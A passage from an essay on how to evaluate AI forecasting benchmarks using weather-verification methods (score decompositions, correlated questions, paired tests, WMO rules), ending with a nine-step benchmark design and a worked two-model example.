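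Binning also breaks Murphy's decomposition, because its three terms always add up to the Brier score only if all forecasts in a bin are identical. With three bins, J has a calibration error of 0, a discrimination of 0.09 and an outcome uncertainty of 0.25. Those give 0.16, but J's Brier score is 0.17. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed what is missing:

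$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{outcome uncertainty} + V - C .$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the forecasts within their bins, and $C$ is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within the bins. J's forecasts are ten points either side of 20% and 80%, so $V$ is 0.01. This variation is unrelated to the outcomes, so $C$ is 0 and the sum is 0.17.

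The error can go in either direction. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe studied 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the Brier score of 0.19, because differences between forecasts in the same bin carried information. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding the two extra terms to discrimination, which makes it much less sensitive to the number of bins.

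CORP, a method by Dimitriadis and colleagues, removes the need to choose bins. It assumes only that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours whenever the events with lower forecasts happened more often. Suppose forecasts of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% have the outcomes No, Yes, No, Yes and Yes. The 20% event happened and the 40% event didn't, so CORP merges them and gives both a frequency of 50%. The recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

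As in Siegert's version of the decomposition, the calibration error is how much recalibration improves the Brier score. It is 0.01 for J and 0.0025 for L, and calculating it doesn't require choosing bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for the rain forecasts at Niamey, where always forecasting the observed base rate would have scored 0.244.

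| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The raw ensemble has the worst Brier score but the second-best discrimination, so recalibration would move it from last place to second. The last column makes every forecast look better than it should, because the software recalibrates with the same outcomes it then scores. With so few days, even a perfect forecaster would show some calibration error. CORP therefore includes consistency bands, but Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that these assume independent cases. Rain on consecutive days often comes from the same weather system. Pinson et al.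 (2009) developed consistency bars that also allow for correlation over time.

### Correlated questions

The 4,928 Pacific forecasts cover 56 points along the equator on 88 dates. When one point is unusually warm, its neighbours tend to be warm too, so the set contains far fewer than 4,928 independent tests. AI benchmarks have the same problem when questions share a data series, a settlement date or a cause. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that analysts overestimate the effective size of widely used benchmarks when they treat every prompt as independent.

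Suppose one model's Brier score is 0.02 better than another's over 1,000 questions, and the per-question difference has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the questions are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.011 to 0.029, which is clear evidence that the first model is better.

Now suppose the questions come in 50 groups of 20, such as 20 markets on the same central bank meeting, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. With $m$ questions per group and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

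$$1+(m-1)\rho ,$$

which here is 6.7. The 1,000 questions are worth about 149 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −0.004 and 0.044. The evidence is no longer clear.

A shock that affects every question limits how much information more questions can add. If all the questions ask whether various share prices will rise by the same date, a market crash affects nearly all of them. With a correlation of only 0.05 between every pair, 1,000 questions and 10,000 questions each give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding much more information requires questions with new dates, which the same shock is less likely to affect.

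Non-overlapping forecast periods accumulate slowly at long horizons. *Accounting for News* (2026), a study of company news and share prices, points out that a decade contains about ten non-overlapping one-year periods and five two-year periods. ForecastBench collected its first forecasts in July 2024, so it has had time for only two non-overlapping one-year periods, no matter how many one-year questions it includes.

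### Comparing two forecasters

The most useful way to reduce noise is to compare forecasters on the same questions and analyse the difference in their scores. If they forecast $f$ and $g$ for an event with true probability $q$, the variance of the difference between their Brier penalties is

$$4q(1-q)(f-g)^2 .$$

When two models forecast the same questions, luck affects the difference between their scores only where their forecasts differ. On the later Polymarket questions in the study by Li and colleagues, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. The 95% interval for the Brier score was 0.173 to 0.193 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6. These intervals overlap, and a test that treated the two scores as independent would find no significant difference. The paired comparison, which uses the same answers, found that Opus 4.6, the newer model, was significantly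 worse.

Pairing removes the luck that both forecasters share on a question, but it doesn't make the questions independent. An analyst can allow for this with a cluster or block bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of questions that share, for example, a settlement date, topic or data source. Software draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the average score difference, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If questions are related in more than one way, the analyst should try each grouping and be wary of a result that holds under only one.

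The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare forecasts, accounts for correlation over time. The analyst averages the score differences within each round and then across rounds, and divides the result by a standard error that includes the correlations between nearby rounds. Suppose a benchmark asks four-week questions every week for a year. Consecutive rounds share three of their four weeks of news, so if weekly news is independent, score differences from rounds one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance of the average is then about 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times as large as for independent rounds, so the 52 rounds give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

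All these methods need a reasonable number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard errors come out too small when there are few groups, and that many language-model benchmarks draw on only 2 to 10 sources. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that groups of very unequal size also make standard errors too small. ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from a handful of sources, so resampling by source would be unreliable, and resampling by date is safer.

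*Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) scored a system's monthly rankings of economic factors over 36 months by their correlation with the actual rankings. Resampling single months gave an interval from −0.023 to 0.282, while resampling blocks of six months gave 0.039 to 0.228, which excludes zero. Neighbouring months were slightly negatively correlated, so a somewhat narrower interval is plausible, but it can mislead because 36 months contain only six separate blocks of that length. The paper treats its result cautiously, which seems right.

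### How many questions are enough

The variance formula makes it possible to calculate how many questions a comparison needs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, did this for a benchmark that compares AI systems with Polymarket prices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true Brier difference of $\delta$ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a benchmark needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 4q(1-q)\,\overline{(f-g)^2}}{\delta^2}$$

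independent questions. The bar marks an average over the questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assumed that events have a 50% chance and that the two forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points. The numerator is then 0.139, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 1,392 questions and detecting 0.02 takes 348.

The answer depends heavily on how much the forecasters disagree. The last column below uses the earlier grouping, with 20 questions per group and a correlation of 0.3.

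| Typical gap between the forecasts | Independent questions to detect 0.01 | With grouped questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 620 | 4,100 |
| 15 points | 1,390 | 9,300 |
| 25 points | 3,860 | 25,900 |

A two-sided test, which doesn't assume in advance which forecaster is better, needs 27% more questions. If the questions are lopsided, the test needs fewer of them for the same gap because $q(1-q)$ is smaller, but forecasters tend to differ by fewer points on such questions, so a difference of 0.01 is harder to achieve.

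Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 50 rounds of seven markets. This is probably optimistic because it assumes the markets are independent. They consider that assumption reasonable because the markets cover varied topics, but they choose markets by trading volume and current interest, which may well produce several on the same news story.

Smaller tests can detect only large differences. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same researchers compared five ways of coordinating AI agents on 100 markets. No difference between any two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With a typical gap of 15 points, 100 independent markets can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.037, even without that correction.

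The width of Metaculus's intervals also depends on how much the bots and professionals disagree. In the second quarter of 2025, the interval for the gap between them extended 8.6 points either side of the average, based on 93 questions. In spring 2026 it extended only 3.6 points, based on 99 questions. Six extra questions can't explain that much narrowing. The intervals imply that the difference on a typical question fell from about 42 points to about 18, probably because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals'.

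If the professionals' true lead were the 1.25 points observed in spring 2026, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 rounds of 99. The near-tie on 99 questions rules out a large human lead, but a small lead for either side remains quite possible. The ranking of the leading bots is similarly uncertain. The winner averaged 18.9 points (interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the sixth-place bot averaged 14.2 (10.3 to 18.1).

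### Probabilities from repeated answers

Testers often ask a model the same question several times because its answers vary. If each answer is Yes or No, they can use the share of Yes answers as the probability, so the number of repetitions affects the score.

Suppose a model says Yes with probability $p$ each time, the event has probability $q$, and the tester asks $m$ times. The expected Brier score is

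$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q) + \frac{p(1-p)}{m} .$$

The last term is the same small-sample penalty that counting model runs adds to the RPS. If two models both answer Yes half the time and the tester asks one of them 5 times and the other 50 times, their expected scores differ by 0.045, although they are equally good. That is more than four times the 0.01 difference in the sample-size example.

The penalty also rewards overconfidence, since it is smallest when the model always gives the same answer. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated that for an event with a 25% chance, the weather ensemble with the best expected Brier score produces the event 0% of the time if it has two runs, 17% if it has four and 21% if it has eight. Numeric forecasts have the same bias. With four runs, the ordinary CRPS is best when the ensemble's underlying spread is only 63% of the true spread.

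Ferro's remedy is a "fair" score, which has its best expected value when the runs come from the same distribution as the outcome. For the Brier score, if $i$ of $m$ runs produce the event, it is

$$\left(\frac{i}{m}-o\right)^2 - \frac{i(m-i)}{m^2(m-1)} .$$

The subtracted term estimates the small-sample penalty. If 3 of 10 answers are Yes and the event doesn't happen, the ordinary score is 0.090 and the fair score is 0.067. When the event doesn't happen, one Yes in ten answers gets the same fair score as none, because otherwise a model would gain by never saying Yes. In seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, the correction lowered scores by about 5% and usually didn't change which centre scored better.

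The formula is undefined for a single answer, because one draw gives no information about how much the answers vary. It also assumes that draws are independent. Separate runs of the same prompt fit that assumption well, but ten answers in one conversation do not, because the model can see its earlier replies. Ferro gives a version for draws whose correlation is known, but estimating the correlation from the same draws makes the score unfair again.

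When a model answers the same question several times with a stated probability, random variation in its answers raises the expected Brier score of their average. If the answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single answer adds 0.01 to the expected score and an average of five adds 0.002. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the sample variance divided by the number of answers. The log score has a similar bias. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) found that it favours larger ensembles when forecasters fit a normal distribution to the runs, and derived a corrected version.

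Whether to apply the correction depends on what the benchmark compares. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation for the scoringrules software, points out that people who act on a forecast see only the draws, so the software scores the draws as issued by default. That suits a tournament in which entrants submit finished forecasts, since averaging many answers is part of what a good system does. The corrected, or fair, score suits a comparison of underlying models, especially if the tester ran the expensive ones fewer times.

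## An evaluation design based on weather and climate verification

Weather and climate services calculate several scores under shared rules instead of looking for a single score that is free of all these distortions. The rules reflect a view of what makes a forecast good.

### Consistency, quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, quality and value. A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own judgment. It has quality if it matches what happens, and it has value if it helps people make better decisions.

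Consistency is the reason for using proper scores. An organiser cannot look up what a language model believes but can check whether its answers agree with each other. If a model gives a 5% chance of inflation above 4% but sets its 90th percentile at 5% inflation, the two answers conflict, because that percentile implies at least a 10% chance of inflation above 4%. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's complaint that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency". A benchmark that records only a Yes, a No or a best guess forces every forecaster to leave out uncertainty in this way.

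Most scores measure a forecast's quality, but a high-quality forecast isn't always valuable. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but helps hardly anyone. Murphy also noted that a forecast can score better on one measure of quality and become less valuable.

Weather centres estimate the value of forecasts by imagining users who can pay for protection. The careful forecaster in the river town gave a 20% chance of flooding on 100 days, 20 of which flooded, and a 1% chance on 900 days, 9 of which flooded. A shopkeeper can put up barriers for $5 a day or lose $100 in a flood, so barriers are worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 5%. Following the forecasts costs $500 for barriers and $900 for the nine floods on the other days. A shopkeeper who knew only the long-run rate of 2.9% would never put up barriers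 and would lose $2,900, while one with perfect forecasts would spend $145. The forecasts save $1,500 of a possible $2,755, or 54%. They are worth nothing to a neighbour whose barriers cost $30 a day, because those barriers are worthwhile only when the chance of a flood is above 30%, and the forecasts never go above 20%.

CAWCR says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences. In the shopkeeper's example, reporting the honest probability seems better, because 20% is enough to make the shopkeeper act, and exaggerating it to 40% would lead the neighbour to waste money.

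Current benchmarks provide little evidence about value. Governments often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still thought AI systems were behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

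### The rules of the World Meteorological Organization

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, sets common rules for the centres that run global forecasting models. Its manual (WMO, 2023, updated in 2024) lists the scores each centre must calculate. For forecasts made from many model runs, these include the error of the average run, the spread of the runs and the CRPS. WMO also recommends that centres submit tables of forecast probabilities against outcomes, which a lead centre uses to calculate Brier skill scores, calibration diagrams, a measure of discrimination, and diagrams of value like the shopkeeper's 54%.

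Many of the detailed rules guard against distortions that also affect AI benchmarks.

| WMO rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Score every 24 hours of lead time separately | An average that depends on the mix of horizons |
| Use the same climatology at every centre | Skill that depends on each centre's choice of reference |
| Set some thresholds at percentiles of the local climate | Thresholds that are trivial in one place and extreme in another |
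| Average the squared errors before taking the square root | The incentive to exaggerate that comes from taking each square root first |
| Resample blocks of about three days to get intervals | Treating neighbouring days as independent |
| Report counts of surface forecasts, not percentages | Hidden sample sizes |
| Compare surface forecasts only at stations that every centre scored | Rankings that reflect different questions |

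The centres send in their results every month. ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)* explains that ECMWF collects and compares the scores for single-run forecasts, although it is also a competitor. Each centre calculates its own scores, and for many-run forecasts it checks most variables against its own estimate of the atmosphere's state. This system depends on trust between public agencies, and an AI benchmark should not rely on such trust.

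WMO's rules also introduce a distortion, because the tropical cyclone scores cover only storms that reached sustained winds of 34 knots. The scores measure what share of those storms a model detected and how large its errors were in track and central pressure, but none penalises a model for predicting storms that never formed. This is the forecaster's dilemma, in which checking forecasts only after a disaster rewards forecasters who always predict one.

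#### Seasonal forecasts

A climate centre forecasts each winter only once, so evidence accumulates slowly. WMO's earlier *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* therefore treats error bars as essential. It calls for measures of discrimination, calibration and squared-error skill wherever they apply, with seasons and lead times kept separate. It also rules out plain persistence as a reference for squared error, because seasonal forecasts beat it too easily. The current manual strongly recommends error bars for seasonal forecasts but doesn't require them.

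WMO's guidance on checking operational seasonal forecasts, publication No. 1220, grew out of guidelines that Simon Mason wrote in 2011. In *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, Mason argues that each score should measure one attribute, since a combined score can hide useful information, as the earlier example of the overconfident forecaster showed. In another invented example, ten years of forecasts cover below-normal, normal and above-normal rainfall. When two years fell in different categories, the forecasts identified the wetter year about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet their ranked probability skill score of −0.005 suggests that they are useless.

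Results by group can matter as much as results by attribute. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) found that skill was modest on the global average but varied markedly with season and location, and was higher in the tropics. A farmer in the tropics who saw only the global average might ignore a useful forecast.

#### Changing the rules

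WMO's 2011 revision of its procedures for single-run forecasts introduced a finer grid and a common climatology, according to slides by ECMWF (2011). The slides plot three models' temperature scores calculated with a climatology from the 1980s and with a newer one, which shows how much of a change in score comes from the reference. A WMO working group also planned to run the updated system in parallel with the old one during the transition.

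### Nine steps for an AI benchmark

The same principles suggest a design for evaluating AI forecasters. The organiser has to finish the first four steps before anyone submits a forecast.

1. Write the questions in groups, such as conflict, prices and company news, and record each group's base rate from earlier data. Otherwise, knowledge of how often such things happen will look like insight into particular events.
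2. Ask numeric questions as quantiles, with at least five percentiles. A single threshold can reverse a ranking.
3. If some questions need bins, set the cut-points from past changes over the same horizon and fix them before forecasting starts. Moving the cut-points can change which forecaster wins.
4. Choose proper scores in advance, and publish the code that calculates them. Proper scores can disagree, so someone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that favours a preferred model.
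5. Report every group and horizon separately. An overall average depends on the mix of questions, and a system may be good at one week and useless at six months.
6. Publish reference forecasts for the same questions, including a base rate, a blend of the latest value and the long-run average, and an exact copy of any price in the prompt. Without the copied price, a model that repeats the market looks like an expert.
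7. Compare models on the same questions, and resample whole clusters of related questions to get an interval. Twenty markets on one central bank meeting are not twenty separate tests.
8. Report rare events separately, using the log score with a published floor, and state how many of the events happened. The Brier score hardly penalises a model that dismisses them.
9. Freeze the method and give it a version number, and after any change publish results under both versions for a while. Otherwise a score can move although no forecast has changed, as the superforecasters' Brier Index did in 2026.

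*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a May study of capable models' numeric forecasts, includes an extreme case of a bad answer. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might stabilise them, then gave medians about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. In the second and ninth steps, the organiser should therefore decide beforehand what scale to use for each series and how to treat such answers.

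Freezing the method also means recording exactly which model gave each forecast. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* says that centres test their longer-range forecasts on past dates, using the same model version that produces the live forecasts. Scores for one version of a chatbot may not apply to the version people use six months later.

### Two models and 600 questions

Suppose a benchmark has 600 questions on 20 unrelated topics, and two models, Alder and Birch, answer all of them. Half are market questions with the current price in the prompt. Another 200 are about data series, such as food prices or hospital admissions, 7 or 90 days ahead. The last 100 are about rare events that might happen within 90 days and had a base rate of 2% in earlier data.

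Each data-series question comes in two forms, a yes/no question about whether the figure will rise and a request for five percentiles. A conventional leaderboard uses the yes/no form and averages the Brier score over all 600 questions. The recommended report gives a separate skill score for each group of questions. It compares the models with the market price on market questions, the spread of past changes on data series, and the earlier base rate on rare events. It uses the quantile score for data series and the log score for rare events.

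| Questions | Number | Brier score, Alder | Brier score, Birch | Skill, Alder | Skill, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets, price supplied | 300 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Data series, 7 days | 100 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Data series, 90 days | 100 | 0.226 | 0.226 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rare events, 90 days | 100 | 0.020 | 0.018 | −0.42 | 0.25 |
| **Naive average** | 600 | **0.116** | **0.125** | | |

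Alder ranks first on the leaderboard, and a paired test that resamples whole topics gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.016 for its lead, which excludes zero. The test doesn't justify the ranking, because the problem is what the average measures.

About 85% of Alder's lead comes from the market questions, where Alder always submitted the market price unchanged. Birch typically moved about 12 percentage points away from the price, which made its forecasts worse. Neither model improved on the publicly available price.

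On data series 7 days ahead, Alder's skill is slightly higher than Birch's, by 0.04, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.12. At 90 days, the two models have the same Brier score because they estimated the chance of a rise equally well. But Alder set its 75th and 90th percentiles too far above its median, at about 1.5 and 4 standard deviations instead of 0.7 and 1.3. Birch's skill is higher by 0.21, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.28, and Alder did worse than a forecast based only on past changes.

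Two of the rare events happened. Alder had given every rare event a probability of 0.1%. Birch had given 8% to 20 of them, including the two that happened, and 1% to the rest. Their Brier scores barely differ, but Birch has the better log score, at 0.074 compared with 0.139 for Alder and 0.098 for the base rate. This is weak evidence, because there was a 13% chance that neither event would happen, in which case Alder would have had the better log score.

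Alder ranks above Birch on the leaderboard. In the full report, however, Birch appears better at forecasts three months ahead, there is no clear difference between them at one week, and the market price appears to be a better choice than either model on market questions.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

The steps that depend on repetition are weaker for AI benchmarks because many benchmark questions can be scored only once, such as whether Anthropic will be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. A weather centre forecasts tomorrow's temperature at thousands of places every day, and has decades of records showing what is normal at each one.

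Base rates are hard to establish for one-off events. Protest counts have a long record, but a question about whether a particular minister will resign could be grouped with all ministers, of whom perhaps 5% resign in a given period, or with ministers under investigation, of whom perhaps 40% do. If the minister stays, a model that forecast 20% scores much worse than the 5% reference and much better than the 40% one. Fixing the group in advance stops the organiser from choosing a flattering reference later, but it doesn't make the choice correct. One-off events also lack the past data needed to set bins.

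Paired tests and separate results for rare events still work, but they take much longer to become conclusive. Seasonal forecasting is a better guide than daily weather forecasting. WMO asks for at least 15 years of retrospective seasonal forecasts, but a 15-year set includes only 15 winters. Even 30 years can leave a lot of doubt. Mason describes forecasts of January–March rainfall at Kalbarri, in Western Australia, for 1971 to 2000. Their correlation with actual rainfall was 0.39, but only 0.08 without the three wettest years.

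Simulated worlds can provide some of the repeated trials that real events lack, if skill in simulation carries over to real events. Alexander notes that researchers can also find the true answer to a conditional question by changing one thing in a saved game of Freeciv and replaying it.

#### Leaked answers

Climate scientists also routinely back-test their forecasts, and the results often overstate the forecasts' skill. A statistical model can pick up chance patterns in the same years used to test it. Mason cites advice to leave out 40% to 60% of the record at each stage of such a test, but most seasonal records are too short for that.

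The problem is harder with language models, because the answers can leak in through training data or search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January–September of that year. One page dated January mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. A search for "wuhan" restricted to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Filtering out misdated pages wouldn't fix the Wuhan search, because a modern search engine uses later data to rank old pages.

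Official training cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt claimed a later cutoff. The model may have guessed the date from earlier reports. None of the nine steps fixes a leaked question, so the headline results should come only from questions that were still open when the models answered. Tests on past events are still useful during development.

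#### Contestants who train for the test

WMO's earlier rules recommend the Gerrity score for category forecasts, although forecasters can sometimes manipulate it. WMO considers this harmless for objective models that nobody has trained to exploit the weakness. But AI developers do train models on forecasting scores, so benchmark designers can't make the same assumption.

Even proper scores leave an incentive to gamble when a developer mainly wants to come first. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest with many questions that depend on a 50/50 election. An entry that honestly gives 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that bets everything on one party gets either 0 or 1. The second entry's expected score is twice as bad, but it has an even chance of topping the leaderboard. A developer who enters two systems, one for each party, is certain to have the top entry.

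Resampling by event exposes this trick because the hundred questions count as one. Organisers should also limit the number of entries per developer and publish every entry, including the failures.

If the evaluation method is frozen, developers can tune an AI system to its question templates. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, because the atmosphere doesn't change when a centre learns the scoring rules. The organiser should therefore freeze the scores and references but regularly write new kinds of question. To limit tuning further, the organiser can also give the new questions and their base rates to an outside party before the round and publish them once all the forecasts are in. Quantile questions, proper scores chosen in advance and published reference forecasts work as well for AI as for weather, because they don't depend on repetition or on contestants' goodwill.

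### The case for a single number

A single headline number is useful because most readers will remember only one and developers need a clear target. A report with many results lets each company advertise the ones it won, so Alder's developer could promote its one-week forecasts and Birch's its three-month forecasts. More comparisons also produce more lucky results, since 20 tests of equally good models at the 5% level will produce about one false difference.

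Meteorologists tend to think that one number is not enough. A lecture at a workshop run by WMO (2021) states that "No single score can be used to summarize a set of forecasts". In the invented benchmark, for example, a simple average of the four skill scores gives Birch 0.09 and Alder −0.08. Leaving out the rare events, which is reasonable because only two happened, gives both models 0.04. The organiser could therefore produce a clear winner or a tie by choosing which groups to include.

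This is a reason not to choose the weights late, more than a reason to avoid a headline number. ECMWF has a primary headline score, but it covers one quantity in one part of the world, and ECMWF publishes it with many others. An AI benchmark could similarly name one group and horizon as its headline before any forecasts come in, such as quantile skill on data series 90 days ahead. It could also publish a weighted average, if it fixes the weights in advance and prints the separate results next to it. Making these choices in advance would also limit boasting, because everyone would know beforehand which result was meant to count.

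For surface weather, WMO has centres exchange scores for individual stations and leaves users to combine them. A benchmark can give its users the same choice by publishing every forecast and outcome once the questions settle. A hospital planner could then give most of the weight to forecasts of admissions three months ahead, and a trader could look only at questions where a model's forecast differed from the market price.
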